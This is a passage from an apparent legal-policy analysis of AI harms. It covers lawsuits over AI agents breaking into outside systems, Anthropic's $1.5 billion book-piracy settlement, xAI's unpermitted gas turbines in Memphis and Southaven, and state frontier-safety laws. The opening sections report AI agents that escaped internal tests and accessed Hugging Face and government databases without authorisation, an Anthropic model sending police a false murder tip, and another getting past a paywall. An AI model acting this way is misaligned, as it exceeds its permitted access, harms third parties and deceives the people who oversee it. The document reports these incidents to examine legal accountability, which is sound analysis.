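AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted alone, but a plaintiff still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly where the claim requires it. OpenAI may say that its staff did not know what the agents were doing. That is slightly different from the barred defence, and a judge will have to decide whether the difference matters. Defendants can also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. LASST has a further problem because the statute applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff",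 and LASST is a nonprofit that lost staff hours. The law would be more useful to Hugging Face, because in a negligence suit it would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents' independent choices broke the link between its carelessness and the harm.

LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees. It did not ask for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents it develops or uses. Whitmer hopes this would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. An injunction has a clear advantage over damages here because it does not depend on the size of Hugging Face's loss. But courts are often reluctant to order a defendant simply to obey the law, and OpenAI could answer an accusation of contempt as it can answer the lawsuit,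 by arguing that it did not act knowingly. An order to monitor every test and stop after an escape would be easier to enforce.

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri called the Hugging Face break-in a serious incident and said OpenAI had taken a series of actions in response. He called the lawsuit "completely without merit". By early December there was no public sign of a ruling.

### What public bodies did

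Governments can act without the victim's consent. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all material relating to the intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026)). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced its part in the effort in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter was useful even without a lawsuit, because almost all the evidence about a failed internal test belongs to the company that ran it.

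California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, sent OpenAI a subpoena, and sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company misled the public by claiming strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

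OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Pusateri also said the lawsuit appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Even if this is true, it does not rebut a claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

California does not have to show that it lost money, so it avoids LASST's problem with standing. But to be a public nuisance, an activity must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. One break-in at one company would hardly qualify, which is probably why the state relies on the whole series of incidents. A court that finds a nuisance can make the defendant pay to remove it. In a California case over lead paint, three manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

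The penalties for unfair competition may be much smaller. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted a violation for each person the company misled.

On 28 September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted industry-wide standards. The eight states that sued over ChatGPT's safety in October also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values.

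The Federal Trade Commission confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Novak saw no sign in July of a criminal investigation. Prosecutors using the federal hacking law would face the same problem of intent as Hugging Face.

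### Incidents at other companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack was the most severe incident the company had found, but it was not the only one. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed on 12 November with Whitmer among their lawyers, lists an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Press reports from September attribute both to OpenAI's agents. The Australian intrusion took place in June, before the one at Hugging Face, and became public only three months later. A government cannot seek compensation or check its systems for damage until it learns of the intrusion.

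OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to audit its own work, and the audit uncovered the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. Since then, one of Anthropic's models has sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another has got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. The public bodies lost some staff time and perhaps a fee, which is too little for any of them to sue over.

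KPBS reports that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they should not have. Google is a defendant in the November suit, but the four intrusions described at the start of the complaint involve only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The evidence for Pusateri's "every major AI lab" is therefore good for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but thin for Google.

The total number of incidents depends on what the companies count. California refers to more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, while Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents across the industry. The larger number probably includes many events that harmed nobody, such as an agent trying a website it should have left alone. Outsiders cannot check this because the developers hold the logs, and California says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80.

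The nonprofits in the November suit want the court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. A judge is much less likely to grant this than LASST's narrower request, because the judge would have to weigh the benefits of an entire industry against risks that experts disagree about. But the order would remove one of OpenAI's objections to California's and Florida's lawsuits, because it would also bind OpenAI's main American competitors.

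## Anthropic's book settlement: paying afterwards for training data

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the rights holders of almost half a million books, in the largest copyright class action settlement in history. Three authors had sued on behalf of the rest, few of whom could have afforded to sue alone. The money compensates the rights holders for Anthropic's downloads from pirate websites, but not for training AI models on books, which the judge had ruled lawful.

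### What Anthropic copied

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts of *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In early 2021, soon after Anthropic's founding, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

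Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, "for legal reasons", but kept its copies. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

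Engineers trained models on sets of books chosen from this library. Alsup accepted, for the sake of argument, that the trained models had memorised the books almost word for word. But Anthropic had added filters between the models and the public, and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work.

### The ruling of June 2025

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company asked Judge Alsup to rule before trial that its copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it.

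Alsup held that training was fair use. Anthropic had used the books to build a system that writes new text, a purpose he called "exceedingly transformative", and no copies had reached the public. The authors argued that the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed this was true, but held that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He compared training the models to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also creates competitors.

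He also allowed the scanning, because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic destroyed, and Anthropic did not share the digital copies outside the company.

The pirated library was different, because each download took the place of a copy that Anthropic could have bought. Anthropic argued that the downloads were a step towards training. Alsup rejected this because the company had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, and hundreds of engineers could use them for other purposes. He doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it deleted the file straight after training, but he did not need to decide that. Anthropic's later purchase of some of the same books might reduce the damages but would not excuse the piracy. He sent the claims over the pirated library to trial.

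### The dispute over training

Aparna Sridhar, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, said in NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that "training AI on books is fair use under copyright law." OpenAI and Meta have also argued that unlicensed training is legal and that AI could not work without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). A model needs billions of words, and Anthropic told Judge Alsup that negotiating with each owner would cost more than it could expect to gain. If developers cannot build a useful model that way, readers and patients lose the benefits it would have brought them.

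The authors replied that a market for training licences was already forming and that Anthropic should have used it. Lost licence fees count as a harm only if authors have the right to charge for training, which the court had to decide. Alsup accepted that a market could develop but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. The Copyright Alliance, an organisation of rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that he passed over market harm, the most important of the four fair use factors.

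Bartz told NPR that AI companies were trying "to put us out of a job". An author's loss to a new competitor, like a worker's loss to automation, comes through the market, so it fits the definition of an externalised cost poorly. The author's case differs, though, because the competitor was trained on the author's own book.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had not shown that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He suggested that better evidence could defeat fair use in many cases. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, since one person with a model can produce countless books. Chhabria has the better argument about scale, but authors still need to show that they are losing sales. A Delaware judge had earlier ruled against a company that trained a legal search tool on a rival's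 material, but Alsup treated that case as different because the tool did not write anything new.

### Why Anthropic settled

Owners who register a copyright in time can ask for statutory damages without proving their losses. The court or jury sets a sum for each work, however many copies the infringer made. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was breaking the law. Anthropic's internal messages would have helped the authors prove wilfulness.

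In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent a class of everyone who owned the rights to a qualifying book in the two larger pirate collections. The list of qualifying books eventually contained 482,460 works. The table shows how much this changed Anthropic's potential liability.

| Award per work | One author with two books | All 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent infringement) | $400 | $96 million |
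| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $1,500 | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $6,218 | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $60,000 | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $300,000 | $72.4 billion |

In the same month as the settlement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. It could pay the $1.5 billion settlement from that money and keep almost nine tenths of it. The maximum award would have cost more than five times the amount raised. Before the parties had a final list of works, Anthropic told the federal appeals court that it faced hundreds of billions of dollars in potential damages at a trial four months away.

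The maximum was never likely. But assuming the authors had an even chance of winning at trial, and leaving legal costs aside, settling at $3,109 per work was cheaper for Anthropic if it expected to owe more than about $6,200 per work after losing, roughly a fifth of the ordinary maximum. With evidence of wilfulness, a jury could easily have awarded more than that.

The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had asked the appeals court to undo the class, and a jury could have awarded only the minimum statutory damages. Even a large verdict carried risks, since courts have questioned whether very large totals violate the defendant's right to due process. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, relied on these risks when she rejected objections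 that the payment was too low.

### Payments and remaining lawsuits

Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. She awarded the owners' lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested, and two law firms that she left out of the award have appealed (Berg 2026, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*). Fees and expenses, including a reserve for running the settlement, take about 8% of the fund, or roughly 9 cents for every dollar that reaches an owner. Shavell reports a dollar or more for the liability system as a whole, but the 9 cents leaves out what Anthropic paid its own lawyers.

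The three authors who brought the case received $15,000 each for their work on it. Graeber, one of the three, told NPR that he had turned down jobs over more than two years and was "much poorer for this settlement". Victims who sue on behalf of a group bear costs that the other members do not, and the judge's award probably did not cover Graeber's.

Payments started in late November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026), the novelist Courtney Milan said she had received her first payment and that owners should get about $2,200 per work for now. This is about 70% of the total, because Anthropic is paying in instalments. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* gives September 2027 as the deadline for the last $450 million, although Milan expects the rest early next year.

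For most books the author and publisher can each take half by default, so an author may receive about $1,500. Educational books have no default split. *Accord Anthropic* (Gary, 2026) describes complaints from authors that some textbook publishers are claiming 85% to 95% of the money. Whether those claims are valid depends on contracts that mostly predate generative AI. An author disputing a few thousand dollars can easily spend more on a lawyer, while a publisher can spread its legal costs over hundreds of titles.

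The settlement covers only Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025. It does not cover anything Claude writes or give Anthropic a licence for the future. *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that owners of 1,802 works opted out, some hoping to win more on their own. If they won the maximum for every work, Anthropic would owe them $270 million.

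Some of those owners have sued, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Music publishers filed further suits against Anthropic between January and October 2026 over lyrics and compositions, and it faces four copyright actions in Canada. Anthropic says it will defend itself vigorously. Reddit has separately sued Anthropic over its use of Reddit's data, and in September a court narrowed that suit to claims such as breach of contract.

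Other disputes have ended in licences for future use, which Anthropic's settlement does not include. Universal Music reached such a deal with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music reached one with Udio's competitor Suno a month later.

### Whether copying first paid off

The best-known price for a book licence comes from HarperCollins, which in 2024 offered authors of some older non-fiction a deal with a technology company, reportedly Microsoft. The deal paid $5,000 per title for three years of AI training, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licensing all 482,460 works would have cost $2.4 billion, $900 million more than the settlement. On this comparison Anthropic saved money, but the licence would also have let it continue training on the books, and many owners might have refused to license theirs.

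But under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could train on books without licences if it had lawful copies, and a second-hand book costs a few dollars. The $3,109 it paid per work was far more than buying and scanning the same books would have cost. If the company had started buying in 2021, it could have avoided the claims that went to trial. It could not have known then that a judge would approve training on bought books, but pirating them did not reduce the risk of an unfavourable ruling.

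Anthropic gained time, but nobody outside the company knows how much that time was worth. In the settlement, Anthropic says that none of its commercially released models were trained on the two pirated collections. Alsup found that it had trained some models on parts of them. Both can be true if those models were internal. Experiments on pirated books may still have taught its engineers which kinds of text to buy later. If those experiments accounted for even 1% of the company's $183 billion valuation, they were worth more than the settlement cost. Anthropic's stock-market listing has since raised about $93.5 billion, more than sixty times the settlement.

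The threat of damages was probably weak when Mann made the downloads. Anthropic had raised only $124 million by May 2021, about a third of the minimum award on the listed works, so it could not have paid. By the time the authors sued, it had enough money to do so. Many startups that take such risks never grow that large, and their victims would recover little.

The settlement gives other developers a strong reason not to use pirate sites. It gives them much less reason to pay authors, because a company that follows Alsup's ruling can buy a used book, scan it and train on it, and the author earns nothing. Unless an appeals court disagrees with him, the $1.5 billion is a one-time payment for pirating books, which developers can avoid, rather than a continuing payment for training data.

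### Why this claim succeeded

The authors did not have to prove that Anthropic's copying had caused them any loss, whereas the families suing OpenAI must connect a chatbot's messages to a death. The copying itself was the violation, and Congress had already set a range of damages for it.

Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies, but fewer than 500,000 works qualified for the settlement, partly because of duplicates and partly because of the eligibility conditions. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* explains that a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely American copyright registration. Several Italian publishers asked to be included and failed. They can still sue, but an owner who did not register in time generally has to prove actual losses, which may be no more than the price of a copy.

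The evidence was also unusually good. Anthropic had downloaded catalogues with the two larger collections, listing titles, authors and identifying numbers that the lawyers could match to copyright registrations. The class did not include Books3, which had no such catalogue. A victim of an AI-written phishing email has no comparable evidence.

Authors could afford to sue because their claims were combined. Their lawyers put the total work, including work still to come, at 34,000 hours, worth about $27 million at their normal rates. That is $56 for each book in the class, but no author would spend $27 million to recover a few thousand dollars. Anthropic, unlike Character.AI, also had the money to pay.

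Legislatures could use fixed sums for other small harms, but they can easily set them too high. Illinois allows people to claim $1,000 or more when a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle such claims. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the fast-food chain White Castle could owe damages for every scan of an employee's finger, which the company estimated at more than $17 billion. The legislature then limited each person to one recovery. A similar law could set a fixed sum for each time a chatbot claims to hold a medical licence, as Pennsylvania says a Character.AI bot did. The company's logs would provide the evidence, and users would not have to prove that they had lost anything by believing the chatbot.

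## xAI's Memphis data centre and reviews of social impact

Elon Musk founded xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, and his rocket company SpaceX has owned it since February 2026. People who live near xAI's data centres cannot claim a fixed sum for noise or dirty air, unlike the owners of the books Anthropic pirated, who could claim one for each book. They rely instead on a permit system, in which a regulator decides how much a plant may pollute before anyone builds it. xAI built and ran dozens of gas turbines before it had permits, and argues that it did not need them.

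### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI announced Colossus, its first Memphis data centre, in June 2024 and says it built the machine in 122 days inside a disused appliance factory. The public grid could not deliver enough power that quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines, eventually 35 of them. A local rule let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit, as Jacobs, in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*, explains. The county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived. Going off the grid may not even have worked. According to a summary of a CNBC film by Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, the data centre's load damaged the turbines, and xAI returned to the public grid with gas units and batteries in reserve.

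The little air data measured for this site is mixed. The City of Memphis tested the air at three places in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants it measured, but it did not measure ozone, which forms downwind of turbine exhaust. TIME reported that August that researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had used satellite data to find that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. Peak levels do not measure how much pollution residents breathe over a year, and neither study could show whether anyone fell ill.

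xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, but most of its power plant, including the turbines, is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, is suing xAI, and its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the following chronology. On 25 July 2025 xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plans. Four days later the regulator replied, in two paragraphs, that the turbines were exempt from permitting because each would stay on a trailer and leave within twelve months. By the end of August 18 turbines were on the site, and by December there were 27. Meanwhile xAI applied for a permit for a different, permanent set of turbines with pollution controls. It received the permit on 11 March 2026, at least four months after the temporary plant had begun powering the data centre.

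The temporary plant kept growing. Reuters obtained emails between regulators and xAI's consultants showing 57 turbines in Southaven by July 2026 and two more at another site (*Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*). State regulators counted 69 temporary turbines in Southaven that month, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). By November it had also installed eight converted jet engines under state permits that environmental lawyers have challenged (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*).

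A plant that could emit more than 100 short tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides needs a federal permit. Estimated emissions at Southaven are far above that.

| Turbines | Potential nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 without permits, December 2025 | 1,733 | Plaintiffs' expert (NAACP) |
| 33 without permits, April 2026 | 2,508 | Plaintiffs' expert (NAACP) |
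| 30 of the 57 in Southaven, July 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | Reuters, from manufacturers' data |
| Whole plant, autumn 2026 | Over 5,000 | Plaintiffs' lawyers (Tom's Hardware) |
| 41 permanent turbines with a permit | Almost 425 | xAI's consultants, cited by the NAACP |

The 41 permitted turbines could emit only a quarter as much as the first 27 unpermitted ones, mainly because of pollution controls. The NAACP says that in April only the 14 smallest turbines had adequate controls. Three of the five estimates come from xAI's opponents, but the Reuters figure is similar. All five are calculations of what the turbines could emit, because no measurements from the exhaust stacks are public. By running turbines without a permit, xAI avoided both the controls and the required emissions monitoring, which would have produced the best evidence about its pollution.

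### Neighbours, jobs and the value of speed

Reuters found that about 46% of residents within five miles of the plant on the Mississippi side are Black, compared with 33% across the county. On the Tennessee side the figures are 94% and 52%, and those residents had no say in Mississippi's permit. Estimated asthma rates were above the county average in 27 of the 28 nearby census tracts. This shows that the neighbours were already more vulnerable, but not that the turbines caused any asthma.

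The noise is easier to link to the plant. Residents of Colonial Hills, the nearest neighbourhood, compare it to jet engines, and Gaffney reports that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. Taylor Logsdon, who bought her house there for $79,000, doubts that her family could afford to move. Some residents have sued xAI for nuisance, negligence and emotional distress, and xAI has asked the court to dismiss their claims. MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026) reports that the residents call the company's arguments about jobs, the benefits of AI and national security "a sideshow".

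Jobs and taxes matter to officials. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court in support of xAI and cited about $20 billion of investment in the state (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*). Memphis's city council voted to spend a quarter of xAI's city property taxes in neighbourhoods within five miles of its site, so at least some of the gain goes to the people who bear the harms. Mississippi's public stands to gain less than the $20 billion figure suggests, because the state exempted the company's computing equipment from sales tax and a data centre needs few workers once it is running.

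The revenue at stake explains the company's hurry. Gaffney quotes an estimate that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, the 495 megawatts that xAI had installed by December 2025 could support almost $5 billion of revenue a year, or $13.6 million a day. The Clean Air Act allows a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which is less than 1% of that daily revenue. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, about a quarter of the revenue. Profit would be lower than revenue, and xAI may earn less per megawatt than estimated. But a company that expected to pay only one daily penalty would have a strong financial reason to build first. The penalties would go mainly to the federal treasury, not to the neighbours.

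### The Clean Air Act lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under a provision that lets private parties enforce the Clean Air Act when regulators do not. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties. xAI's main defence is that it relied on a letter from the state, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

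That defence is reasonable for the turbines xAI installed in 2025 but much weaker for the later ones, because the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that even temporary turbines above the emission thresholds need permits, and xAI then more than doubled its fleet. But federal policy has been inconsistent. The EPA told Reuters that it was considering "regulatory flexibilities" for portable units, and in July its head backed a government motion to end the lawsuit (Kanu and Wittenberg 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*).

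The Justice Department had filed that motion in June, arguing that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by endangering the power supply for AI the military uses (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026)). On 19 October Chief Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let the government end it (The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026)). She did not consider the national security concerns relevant (Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules and that the regulator's letter does not bind the court.

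The judge has not decided whether xAI owes penalties. As of her second ruling, she had also not decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continues (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). The government asked on 30 November for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). If a higher court holds that the government can end such suits, neighbours could enforce the act only when the administration in office does not object.

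### How a permit review works, and why the order matters

A company that wants to build a large source of air pollution must first apply for a permit. It has to model how the exhaust will spread and show that the plant will not raise pollution above federal limits. The regulator then sets an emission limit based on the best available control technology, meaning the largest reduction it considers achievable after weighing energy use and cost. The regulator publishes a draft permit, takes public comments, and either refuses the permit or grants it with conditions. Opponents can appeal, as the NAACP and two local groups did in April 2026 over the 41 permanent turbines (NAACP (2026)).

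The National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law, also requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions. The study can cover far more than air, including noise, traffic and effects on a neighbourhood. But the Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989) that the act only requires an informed decision, so an agency can predict serious harm and approve the project anyway. An air permit review is narrower but can stop construction.

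Reviewing a plant after construction can change even a fair regulator's decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant will bring its owner $100 million, cost $80 million to build, and do $40 million of harm to neighbours. Before construction, the regulator should refuse, because building the plant would leave society $20 million worse off. Once the plant is built, the $80 million cannot be recovered. Closing it would give up $100 million to avoid $40 million of harm, so the regulator should let it run. The company therefore gains by building before the review. The Justice Department's argument has the same structure, since it could warn that a shutdown would endanger military operations only because xAI was already running the turbines.

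Public participation was also less useful because xAI built first. Nobody asked residents about the temporary turbines. Mississippi held a hearing on the permanent plant in February 2026, at a few days' notice, when 27 turbines were already on the site (CNA's *NAACP sues Musk's xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines*). It approved the plant three weeks later. The NAACP and its lawyers also complained that a hearing was held on election day, nearly three hours from the affected neighbourhoods, and said that internal documents showed heavy pressure to approve the permit quickly (El Cronista's *Elon Musk creó un nuevo plan para ser el dueño absoluto*).

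Other states have also shortened reviews for data centres. In December 2025, Louisiana's utility regulator voted to let power companies skip a rule meant to make them look for the cheapest supply. The power company Entergy has used this to apply for seven more gas plants for a $50 billion Meta data centre, and the regulator expects to vote on the application on 16 December 2026. WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026) reports that three local groups have asked a court to block the vote, arguing that the public had no proper notice of the change. The regulator says it did not change a rule. An expert for the groups says the change exposes existing customers to unreasonable financial risk, so they could pay part of Meta's costs through their electricity bills.

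### The nearest equivalents for AI models

xAI needed a permit for its permanent turbines but not for Grok, which the hundreds of millions of people on Musk's social network X can use. Around New Year 2026, users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry. A reviewer with an hour to test it before release would probably have found the problem.

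Some laws require assessments of AI systems, but almost all apply to organisations that use the systems to make decisions about people.

| Instrument | Who must do it | When | Published? | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use | A summary, for public bodies | Not by itself |
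| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions | Before launch | Yes | Yes, at the two highest risk levels |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Firms using AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Yearly and after major changes | No, but the attorney general may demand it | No |
| New York City's hiring-tool audit | Employers and recruiters | Within the year before use | A summary | Yes, on paper |

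Under the EU's AI Act, the user of a high-risk system must describe whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will supervise it, and how people can complain. The user then notifies a national authority but does not need its approval. The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July. If a town council used Grok to rank applications for housing benefit, the council would have to do this assessment, although xAI knows far more about how the model behaves. The act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models mainly concern safety and copyright.

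Canada's assessment has more force. An official answers more than 100 questions about the system and its safeguards, and the answers produce a risk score that places it at one of four levels. The head of the department must approve a system at the third level, and a committee of ministers must approve one at the fourth. Good safeguards reduce the score by 15%, so a system that scores 80% drops to 68% and moves from the fourth level to the third. But the rules bind only the federal government, so a company can release a chatbot in Canada without answering any of the questions.

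Colorado's law would have applied to private companies, but after strong opposition from industry, legislators postponed it before it took effect and kept working to narrow it. Developers must produce state safety reports for frontier models, which the next section covers, but these focus mainly on catastrophes.

### What a review of a model release could ask

A better review would take place in advance and set binding conditions, as an air permit does, and would use a published questionnaire, as Canada does. A frontier developer would go through it before releasing a new model to the public or adding a feature with new risks to an existing one. The developer would answer the questionnaire, outside testers would check the answers, and the public would have a few weeks to comment. An agency would then have a fixed period to approve the release or attach conditions.

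The agency would ask how many users are likely to be under 18, how the company checks ages, and what the model does when a teenager talks about suicide for months. It could make release depend on the answers. Character.AI, for example, might have had to restrict minors from the start.

The security questions would cover whether the model has ever escaped from a test and who has checked the fix. The agency should be able to block a release over the answers. But a review at release would come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, so this part of the duty would have to begin with internal testing.

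On resources, the company would list the power plants used for the model and their permits. The list would be easy to provide and check, and it would have been useful in Southaven, where Reuters found about twice as many turbines as xAI had acknowledged. The agency could pass the list to environmental regulators without needing any authority over the model's release.

Effects on jobs are the hardest to review. Before release, a developer can say which tasks its model does well but not which employers will cut staff. Requiring figures on business use six months after release would be more realistic and would let governments plan retraining.

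The answers would have legal consequences even if the agency approved everything, because plaintiffs could use them in court and a false answer could bring a penalty. In the United States, a power to block releases would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, particularly if higher courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech.

Delay is a serious objection. Patients and businesses lose something for every month that a useful model waits, and developers update their models so often that a long review of each version would be unworkable. A deadline and a narrow trigger would reduce these losses, and developers would not fall behind rivals bound by the same rule. xAI obtained its permit for the permanent turbines less than seven months after applying, which is a real delay but shorter than the years that companies often warn of.

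Reviews can also become a formality. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found that only 18 of 391 employers had published the audit New York City requires of employers that use automated hiring tools. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider cannot tell which of the others broke it. An agency could avoid this by deciding itself whom the review covers and asking a few questions whose answers can be checked. The Southaven permit suggests that numerical conditions matter even when the hearing is perfunctory, because the permitted turbines have to meet emission limits that did not apply to the temporary ones.

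The objection that nobody can foresee how people will use a general-purpose model is partly right. In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in which society can still change a technology early on but does not know its effects, and by the time it knows them, change is expensive. The early signs of emotional reliance on GPT-4o, for instance, gave OpenAI little idea of how months of conversation could affect a suicidal teenager. A review could require the company to release a model to a limited group first, report what happens, and get approval before expanding. Some risk would remain, but fewer people would bear it, and the company could not yet cite hundreds of millions of customers as a reason for leaving the model alone.

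## State safety laws for frontier developers: California, New York and Illinois

No American state makes a frontier developer get permission before it releases a model. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes developers publish how they manage such risks and lets the state fine the large ones up to $1 million for breaking the law or their own published rules. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

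### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent one. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

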